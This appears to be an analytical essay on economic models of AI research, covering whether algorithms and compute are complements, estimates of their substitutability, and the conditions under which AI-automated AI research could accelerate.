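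Most analysts use a simpler approach and combine algorithms with compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast two formulas for capability (C) in terms of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T.

The first formula, effective compute, has a Cobb-Douglas form, so better algorithms don't increase the percentage gain in capability from a given percentage increase in compute. In the second formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. While A is larger than T, capability is T², so improving the algorithms further has no effect.

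Suppose compute rises from 10 to 1,000, in a laboratory with algorithms at 1,000 and in another with algorithms at 10.

| Formula | A | C when T = 10 | C when T = 1,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × T | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100-fold |
| A × T | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| min(A, T) × T | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000-fold |
| min(A, T) × T | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |

Under the second formula, the two laboratories start with equally capable models and the same number of chips, yet one will gain a hundred times as much as the other from the same new compute. This is the most extreme form of the positive cross-effect between complements. An outside observer could not detect the difference by testing the models and counting the chips.

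If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it takes about three years to increase from 10 to 1,000. During that time, capability grows steadily, by about 20-fold a year in the first laboratory and 4.5-fold a year in the second.

Doubling compute always at least doubles capability in this formula, so only algorithms can be slack. The formula min(A, T) × T therefore allows an overhang of algorithms, where further algorithmic progress has no effect until compute increases, but not Sandberg's hardware overhang. A breakthrough in algorithms can still have a large effect if compute is plentiful. With T at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 increases capability a hundredfold, but raising T from 10 to 1,000 with A at 10 would already have increased it a hundredfold.

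The choice of formula also affects how people measure algorithmic progress. They usually can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as C/T, the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. In the third row of the table, C/T rises from 10 to 1,000 even though the algorithms never change. An analyst who assumed the first formula would report a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, although the increase came from the laboratory having enough compute to use its existing ones.

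### Evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues directly compared how different model designs scale. One comparison was between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest losses achieved at each level of compute, from 10^16 operations upward, then compared how much compute the two designs needed to reach the same loss.

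The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, when transformers first appeared, it needed about 77 times as much. If better algorithms multiplied effective compute by a constant factor, these three ratios would be the same.

Other improvements behaved like simple multipliers. The gap between two common optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training) did not seem to depend on scale, nor did the gap between a modern transformer design and an older one. So A × T may describe some algorithms well and others poorly.

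The Chinchilla law is an algorithmic improvement whose benefit depends on scale. Before 2022, developers followed an earlier scaling law that favored larger models and less data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much switching to the Chinchilla law reduces the compute needed to reach the lowest loss possible under the earlier law with a given compute budget. The reduction is 1.75-fold for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold on the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. This estimate comes from comparing two fitted formulas, not from training pairs of models.

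These results contradict C = A × T, but they are also far from matching C = min(A, T) × T. Under that second formula, an advanced algorithm adds nothing when compute is scarce, yet transformers already had a 7.9-fold advantage at the easier threshold. Moving to the harder threshold made the advantage 3.7 times as large. For the Chinchilla law, moving from GPT-2's scale to PaLM's made its advantage 2.3 times as large, even though PaLM used more than a thousand times the compute.

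Gundlach and colleagues put yearly progress in pretraining algorithms at 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold, so a small training run would miss most of the progress seen at the frontier. If the whole difference is due to the four- to fivefold yearly growth of training compute, each hundredfold increase in compute makes the accumulated algorithms about four to five and a half times as valuable. That multiple would be 1 under A × T and up to 100 under min(A, T) × T. This rough comparison suggests a real but moderate overhang effect, though it assumes that two average rates describe a smooth relationship across a very wide range of scales.

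Cunningham and colleagues point out that capability has also risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Under min(A, T) × T with A held fixed, the slope of that line should halve when compute overtakes algorithms. No such bend has appeared, but this is weak evidence against the formula, because algorithms have been improving at the same time and laboratories may have stayed on the same side of the threshold throughout.

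Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that A × T is the wrong model, but they offer another explanation, which economists call *directed technical change*, for why progress has favored large scales. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than they could get, and they couldn't have tested them anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

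The reply implies that a large overhang of unusable algorithms is unlikely, since nobody would have built one. It also implies that past data may exaggerate how much future algorithms will depend on compute, because the data come from a period when compute was growing quickly. This resembles Jones's distinction between a single technique and the whole menu of techniques. Each algorithm may need a certain scale to work well, but researchers who are free to choose what to look for can adapt to the compute they have.

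Transformers fit this account, because their advantage was already large at the compute levels of the year they appeared. But one example isn't enough to tell how well researchers would do if they had to find algorithms for a fixed amount of compute. Frontier laboratories have never had to work under that limit for long, and academic laboratories are an imperfect guide because they can borrow ideas that others tested at large scale.

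## Estimating how well research labor and compute substitute for each other

Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research compute, range from about 0 (a hard bottleneck) to 2.6 (easy substitution). They rest on indirect evidence because nobody seems to have published a direct experiment, which would give many similar teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare what they discover. Researchers can run that kind of experiment on parameters and data by training hundreds of small models.

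### What laboratories bought as prices changed

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Let w be a researcher's annual pay and r the price of a unit of compute. At the cheapest combination, the ratio of the marginal products equals the ratio of the prices, which for the CES form means

[α/(1−α)] (K/L)^(ρ−1) = r/w.

Taking logarithms, and using 1−ρ = 1/σ, gives

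ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant.

On a logarithmic plot of compute per employee against the relative price of labor, the slope is σ.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their tables give 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the years they list add up to 25. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook. Pay comes from financial statements where these exist (DeepMind up to 2023, OpenAI from 2016 to 2018) and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They price compute at the cloud rental rate of the chips each company was probably using. The research compute series is the weakest, because they estimate it by dividing the training compute of each company's notable models by three. Each company has its own constant in the regression, so permanent differences between companies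 don't affect the slope.

The estimate is σ = 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. With the larger error, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9.

Whitfill and Wu then try a different unit. As models grow, an experiment may have to grow with them to be informative, so they replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for. This number is xK/T, where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. The regression gains one term:

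ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T + a constant.

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty about the data is included. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the Leontief case. With the larger standard error, values up to about 0.7 also fit.

They repeated both regressions in several ways.

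| Variation | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict the price ratio | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row addresses the possibility that some unobserved change raised both pay and the use of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this isn't quite right for raw compute, because a σ of 0.89 would make the inputs mild complements. Neither that estimate nor the 1.49 is statistically distinguishable from 1. Standard errors from only four companies are also unreliable and often too small.

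### Why changing the unit reverses the answer

Both regressions cover the same purchases, but one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, yet its share of research spending rose. This implies that buyers were substituting compute for labor, so σ is above 1. Over the same years, training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. With that price, the same rise in compute's share implies that buyers couldn't easily do without experiments, so σ is below 1.

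A simplified example with invented numbers gives both answers. Suppose that in one year the price of compute falls by a third, pay stays the same, staff doubles, and training compute and research compute both quadruple. Compute per employee doubles while the relative price of labor rises 1.5-fold, so σ is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or 1.71. If we count near-frontier experiments instead of compute, their number hasn't changed, so there are half as many per employee, and each costs 2.67 times as much. σ is then ln 2 / ln 2.67, or 0.71.

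The choice between the two units depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small ones. The comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this varies. A small test was enough to compare two optimizers, but researchers relying on one would have underestimated the benefit of the transformer, which grew with scale. Real research presumably includes both cases, with a σ somewhere between the two estimates.

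The second version also holds x constant. But designing small experiments that predict the results of large ones is one of the main ways more thinking might replace compute. If AI researchers became much better at this, the same chips could run more useful experiments, and a low σ between labor and experiments would matter less.

### The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute

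The one-third ratio comes from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. One critic of the study calculated that the ratio implies OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 was roughly $30 million, although the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The ratio affects the estimate of σ only if it changed over the years. The estimates in the invented example depend on the ratio as follows.

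| Change in the ratio of research to training compute | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 0 | 1.41 |
| Falls by a quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Stays the same | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Doubles | 3.42 | 0 |

A fall of a quarter in one year removes the disagreement, and a larger fall reverses it.

No laboratory has published a decade of figures for the ratio of its other R&D compute to the compute used in its final training runs. Estimates by Denain and Wu imply that this ratio ranged from 3.4 at MiniMax to 9.4 at OpenAI. With that much variation between companies, there is little reason to expect the ratio to have stayed fixed within each of them since 2014. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If research compute had only kept pace with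 the supply of chips, the ratio would have fallen by roughly a quarter each year. But leading laboratories have probably taken a growing share of the world's chips, so their ratios may have fallen more slowly or not at all.

The assumption is most damaging to the second regression, which Whitfill and Wu admit "could be badly wrong" because it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant. With K equal to T/3, the left-hand side becomes ln T − ln L − ln 3, so research compute drops out and training compute appears on both sides. The −0.10 therefore reflects only that headcount hardly varied with the relative price of labor once the regression accounts for training compute.

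A σ of 0 also doesn't fit the hiring record if the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. Laboratories that used staff and these experiments in fixed proportions would then have had no reason to hire anyone, but headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, by Whitfill and Wu's own figures.

One argument Whitfill and Wu give for the second version is that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But any error in the training compute figures then appears on both sides of the equation, so adding them could change the estimate even if raw compute is right. The two results are best read as showing how much the estimate depends on the choice of unit, and neither is a good measurement of σ.

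### Estimates from computer vision and manufacturing

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studies 136 published image-classification and object-detection models from 2012 to 2021. It measures output as a model's improvement over the baselines researchers were using at the time. The inputs are the compute used for the model and its authors' human capital, which a neural network scores from data such as their publication records. In the Cobb-Douglas version, with both tasks combined, a 1 percent increase in compute is associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and a 1 percent increase in human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress.

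To test whether σ is really 1, they add a squared term, which turns the formula into what economists call a *translog* function. With S for human capital, C for compute, and γ and β for their elasticities, the rate of progress g follows

ln g = γ ln S + β ln C + ½ργβ(ln S − ln C)² + an effect of the date.

The squared term is large for lopsided projects, such as a distinguished team with very little compute. If ρ is negative, these projects should do worse than the Cobb-Douglas formula predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated σ on 10,000 random resamples of each dataset and found values that clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

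This gives Cobb-Douglas more support than an assumption would, but only for a narrow question. The study measures the compute used for each published model, which is closer to training compute than to research compute, and its data omit failed experiments. The human capital score is a rough proxy because it reflects whatever predicts citations and journal rank. Random errors in either input tend to shrink the squared term toward zero, the value implied by σ = 1, so the study may find σ close to 1 partly because its measurements are noisy.

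Skeptics of rapid self-improvement have mostly borrowed estimates of σ from outside AI research. In a post quoted in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research and gave the example of American manufacturing, where Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated in 2014 that σ between capital and labor was 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a value of 0.7 would be enough to stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

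A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of −0.43, usually rounded to −0.4. This figure is weak evidence about AI research, because manufacturing doesn't involve a choice between more thinking and more experiments. But it does show that σ below 1 is common enough in production for skeptics to ask why AI research should be different.

### Reasoning back from the maximum speed

In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson tries to answer that question by treating the output ceiling described earlier as the maximum speed of research with today's compute. He gives compute and labor equal weights. The ceiling is about 6 times today's speed at ρ = −0.4, 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy, as reported to him, range from −1.2 to −0.15.

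Davidson then infers ρ from how much AI researchers could plausibly speed up progress without more compute. Suppose trillions of them, as capable as AI could be, started work today with today's chips. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design the rest much better, optimize every layer of software and come up with better ideas. Davidson finds a speedup of less than tenfold implausible, which rules out ρ below −0.3. He finds a speedup of less than thirtyfold somewhat implausible, which counts against ρ below −0.2. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

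The calculation is useful because it turns an abstract parameter into a claim that AI researchers can have opinions about. But it doesn't add evidence, since anyone who believes in a compute bottleneck can say that the maximum speed is low. Davidson acknowledges this and thinks the position deserves exploring.

The equal weights also matter more than Davidson suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor's weight is a third and compute's two-thirds, the ceiling on speed falls from about 6 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. Someone who shares Davidson's intuitions about speed should then put ρ above about −0.12, while someone who trusts a ρ of −0.2 should expect a ceiling that he considers implausible.

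He has several other reasons for expecting a higher ρ than in manufacturing:

- Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, but automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Davidson accepts Jones's explanation that firms eventually find techniques suited to their new mix of inputs, and he thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.
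- Existing estimates cover more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was sixfold.
- Progress needs only one route that isn't short of compute, whether that is small experiments, better data or better software around existing models.

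If we count a better researcher as a larger amount of labor, the sixfold answer would mean that talent already found among humans could take research slightly past the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, which is 5.7 before rounding. Eight guesses are limited evidence, but they are about AI research rather than factories.

Davidson also says that where the substitution parameter falls between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. This slightly understates the difference. Ten times the labor speeds up research 2.8-fold at −0.2 and 3.2-fold at 0, but a thousand times the labor speeds it up 10-fold at −0.2 and 32-fold at 0. Overall, he cautiously estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

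### Research with almost no compute

A reader of Davidson's article objected to the formula itself. The reader imagined AI companies with today's staff whose only compute came from one person with an abacus. Someone in that world could use the same formula to argue that even unlimited compute would make research only a few times faster. Modern chips would help far more than that, so the reader saw no reason to trust the same argument about labor today.

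This form of the objection fails because the sixfold ceiling applies only when both inputs start with equal weight, which they wouldn't in the world with the abacus. If compute and labor have equal weights today and ρ is −0.4, cutting compute to a hundred-millionth of its present amount raises the elasticity of research output with respect to compute from 0.5 to 0.999. Restoring the compute would then make research about 18 million times faster. Davidson made a similar defense, arguing that another researcher would be worth almost nothing with an abacus, whereas real laboratories clearly want both more researchers and more chips.

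The historical version of the objection is much stronger. The reader estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labor by three or four. If the two inputs have equal weights today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 1 percent at ρ = −0.4 and about 8 percent at ρ = −0.2. Effects this small are hard to believe, because that year three researchers with two graphics cards built AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom. A low ρ also implies that compute's share of research spending would have shrunk as chips got cheaper, but it grew.

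Davidson accepted this as a reason to think ρ is above −0.2 if the input is raw compute. He thought the argument mostly doesn't apply if the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude and may have fallen. The argument therefore depends on which of these units is used, which is also the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments can't have been a serious bottleneck. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a strict Leontief form in which experiments were the binding input all along. It is weaker evidence about the future, because labor may have been the scarcer input for much of that decade, and a laboratory short of researchers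 isn't slowed by losing experiments it couldn't have staffed. The number of experiments each leading laboratory could run may also have held steady while the worldwide total fell.

His other answer is that researchers can learn from smaller and smaller experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives a reason to doubt this. In his team's research at the University of Chicago, the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate. If this holds generally, small experiments will mostly yield the less valuable ideas. As with the transformer, though, the pattern may partly reflect where researchers chose to look while compute was growing.

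### Asking managers and running experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive and propose better tests. The most direct test is to randomly vary how much research labor and experimental compute teams get. That is expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

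In principle, three answers are enough to calculate σ. Call the three gains A, B and C. The last one gives the returns to scale, since C = 2^λ. Raising the other two to the power 1/λ removes the effect of crowding and leaves a and b. If the CES form holds, then

a^ρ + b^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ.

The weights have canceled out, so ρ is the only unknown. (The equation always holds at ρ = 0, so that solution counts only if ab = 2, the Cobb-Douglas case.)

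Estimating σ also requires asking how much output would rise if both inputs doubled. One researcher who commented on Whitfill and Wu's study guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and that doubling its chips would raise it 1.18-fold. If doubling both would double output, these guesses imply a σ of about 0.46, a severe bottleneck. If doubling both would raise output only 1.77-fold (1.5 times 1.18), they imply a σ of exactly 1, and the disappointing gains are due to crowding.

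The answers would have to be extremely precise. The next table shows the gain from labor alone, assuming equal weights and constant returns to scale.

| σ | ρ | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

The manufacturing estimate and Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate imply levels of progress that differ by only about 6 percent when one input doubles, but ninefold when it increases a hundredfold. No manager can distinguish a 38 percent gain from a 41 percent gain by intuition. Suppose managers say that doubling both inputs would double progress, and that doubling either one alone would multiply progress by the same factor. If that factor is 1.3, σ is 0.4; if it is 1.4, σ is 0.86; and if it is 1.5, the inputs are perfect substitutes. Averaging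 many managers' answers would reduce random errors but not a shared bias, such as overrating the input they are currently short of.

Asking about a hundredfold increase in researchers would spread the answers out, but no manager has experienced one. The survey would still be worth doing, because managers can probably say which input limits them most today, and that would help estimate the weights.

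Randomized experiments have the same difficulty when the changes in inputs are small. Suppose a laboratory doubles labor for some teams, compute for others, and both for a third group, and leaves the rest unchanged. If luck and talent typically make similar teams' results differ by a factor of about 1.6 (an invented figure), the laboratory would need about 7,000 teams to distinguish a ρ of −0.4 from Cobb-Douglas with reasonable confidence. It would need about 60 teams with tenfold increases and only a handful with hundredfold increases.

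Varying AI labor saves money and also allows much larger changes in labor, since a laboratory can give one team a hundred times as many copies of a model but not a hundred times as many human researchers. The result would apply to current AI systems, which may replace experiments less well than human experts or future systems could. A trial of a few weeks would also measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, before the team had found better ways to use so much labor.

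## Adding feedback from AI to AI research

A CES function describes research effort at a single moment. It might show that a hundred times the labor makes research five times as fast, but not whether research will keep speeding up. That depends on how much labor the new discoveries add and on whether the remaining discoveries are harder to make. With the same σ, progress could accelerate for years or start slowing immediately.

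### The idea-production equation

To follow progress over time, Whitfill and Wu put the CES function inside their equation for the growth of algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ.

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, F(K, L) is the research effort that compute and labor produce together, and θ is a scale factor. The two exponents matter most here:

- λ, at most 1, measures crowding. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up discovery only 1.5-fold.
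- φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as algorithms get better, and if φ is above 1, it rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = θA^(φ−1) F(K, L)^λ.

With φ at 0.75 and constant research effort, each doubling of A lowers its growth rate by 16 percent. Cunningham and colleagues trace the equation to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. They cite evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress in those industries has required more and more research effort. In AI research, AI itself might supply that additional effort.

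### When AI supplies the labor

Whitfill and Wu assume that at some date AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. Let H be human labor, K_inf the compute for running AI researchers, and c the compute one of them needs when A is 1. Total research labor is then

L = H + AK_inf/c.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Once AI researchers far outnumber the human staff, research labor (L) grows in proportion to A.

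One percent more A now affects the growth rate in two ways. It changes it by φ−1 percent directly, which is a reduction if φ is below 1. It also adds one percent to labor, which raises effort by ε_L percent (ε_L is labor's elasticity, as before) and the growth rate by λε_L percent. Growth therefore speeds up if

φ + λε_L > 1.

With fixed research compute, ε_L changes as labor grows, and the direction of the change depends on σ.

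| σ | ε_L as labor grows without limit | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls to 0 | φ > 1 |
| 1 | Stays at 1−α | φ + (1−α)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | Rises to 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here α is compute's weight, which Whitfill and Wu write as γ, so their middle condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. Explosive growth means A would reach infinity in finite time. In reality, some physical limit would stop this first.

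If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a φ so high that a human team of constant size could also have caused one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, they think an explosion is at least possible, citing mixed evidence that φ + λ may exceed 1. Their two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, fall on opposite sides of 1.

These are long-run conditions, and growth can accelerate for a while even if σ is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation of progress after AI has taken over AI research, uses median values equivalent to λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75. The next table uses these values, and then a slightly higher φ, to show how much AI labor could grow before acceleration ended if labor and compute started with equal weight.

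| ρ | σ | φ = 0.75 | φ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.3-fold | 16-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 5.4-fold | 243-fold |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 29-fold | 59,000-fold |

A small change in φ can matter as much as a large change in σ, yet the debate about bottlenecks has mostly been about σ. Algorithmic efficiency also keeps rising after research effort reaches its ceiling. With φ at 0.75, it eventually grows in proportion to the fourth power of time, which means a smaller percentage increase each year.

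### Cheaper experiments

One reader of Whitfill and Wu's study objected that their equation lets better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper but not experiments. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model should also halve the cost of any experiment that involves training one. If A multiplies both inputs, and we ignore the human staff, research effort is F(AK, AK_inf/c). Since F has constant returns to scale, we can take A outside:

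F(AK, AK_inf/c) = A × F(K, K_inf/c).

The last factor is constant as long as the laboratory's hardware is. The idea-production equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ+λ),

and growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. Labor and compute stay in proportion, so neither becomes a bottleneck. With equal weights and ρ at −1, for example, a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises effort only 1.8-fold if it multiplies labor alone, but tenfold if it also multiplies the experiments.

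The objection also affects the estimate of σ. If algorithms make each chip do more research, the true price of experimental compute fell faster than the rental price of chips. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes labor and compute look like complements. The same adjustment also makes it matter less whether they are complements.

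Experiments and AI researchers may not become cheaper at the same rate. Most experiments involve training, whereas AI researchers run on inference, and a trick that speeds up one may do nothing for the other. In the discussion of the study, participants worked out a version with a separate efficiency for each. With σ below 1, the slower one sets the pace, so the number of AI researchers explodes only if φ + λ exceeds 1 for both kinds of efficiency. (The exception is the implausible case where φ for AI labor is above 1 by itself.)

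Whitfill and Wu's main reply is that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments. That number, xK/T, depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both effective research compute and effective training compute, so the ratio stays the same. The frontier model becomes more capable, but an experiment near the new frontier takes as many chips as before. If the number of experiments is fixed and σ is below 1, research effort again has a ceiling.

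This reply assumes that a laboratory always uses its savings to train a more capable model. It could instead train models of the same capability with less and less compute, which would let it run more experiments and more AI researchers. It could later use that enormous workforce to design a much better model, but the lessons would then have to carry over to a far larger training run. This would probably work better for improvements like optimizers than for new designs like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

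### Correcting the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, combine λ and φ into one number, the returns to research:

r = λ/(1−φ).

If research effort doubles, algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles r times. The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1. Using the number of published papers as a measure of effort gives central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty is large and the estimates as a whole fall on both sides of 1. Paper counts also miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision.

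Their other estimate uses data from OpenAI. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of effort. In logarithms, they put annual growth at about 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, or roughly 3-fold, 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold. Compute gets a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96.

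This is the return when both inputs grow. If AI multiplies labor while compute stays fixed, a Cobb-Douglas function gives only a third of the benefit, because labor's weight is one-third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. The OpenAI estimate drops to about 0.32.

The correction is simple and large, but it depends on the same dispute about experiments. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper as fast as they make labor cheaper, both inputs grow and no correction is needed. If σ is below 1 and experiments don't get cheaper, dividing r by three corrects too little in the long run. The two-thirds budget share comes from a single company in a single year, but any share in Ho and Whitfill's range of 59 to 75 percent would still cut r by more than half.

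Forethought reaches its median r of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It raises this to 4 because software progress makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because laboratories could no longer look for algorithms suited to ever larger scales, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen. The compute adjustment thus cuts r by only a quarter. Replacing it with Ho and Whitfill's cut of two-thirds, and keeping everything else, would lower the final figure to about 0.5, and the median simulation would slow down instead of accelerating.

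### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a form for the research function by asking how strong the whole loop is at present. In their basic calculation, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the returns to research;
- the percentage increase in research effort from one percent more capability;
- the percentage increase in capability from one percent better algorithms.

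They set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last is about 6.5 when capability is measured as the exponential of the ECI, so the remaining number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must increase research effort by roughly 15 percent or more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research that much more productive.

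Nobody has measured this directly. For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same range. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

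The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the 9 percent is an average of an effect that has probably been growing, and because the threshold is uncertain. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the effect would have been 17 percent per point. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, while research inputs still triple, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent. In a note published by METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose".

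Spending shares offer another check. If effective AI labor is C^γ times inference compute, as in their earlier formula, the response of research effort to capability is γ multiplied by inference's share of research spending. A response of 0.15 then requires inference to take a little over half of research spending if γ is 0.3, the top of their range, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15. This calculation assumes that laboratories minimize their costs, and it relies on a γ that nobody has estimated well. Still, it shows that a shrinking share for AI labor would be a warning sign. If AI labor and experiments are complements, that share would eventually shrink as AI labor became abundant, and the loop would weaken.

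Some direct evidence suggests that extra AI labor has diminishing returns. METR researchers had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each further one percent improvement cost about $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they can't establish how a large AI workforce would do at a frontier laboratory.

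### Growth spurts

A loop can also pass the threshold and then weaken, which is how the growth spurts described earlier come to an end. For two training processes whose compute costs add up, Cunningham and colleagues write overall efficiency as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

AI improves only the second process. A 1 percent increase in A₂ raises overall efficiency by A₁/(A₁+A₂) percent, and this fraction is also the second process's share of the compute. The share is 50 percent when the two processes are equally efficient, 9 percent after a tenfold improvement in A₂, and 1 percent after a hundredfold improvement.

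If A₂ keeps improving tenfold every year, overall efficiency rises by 82 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. Someone who measured the loop in the first year could correctly report a strong effect but wrongly expect it to continue.

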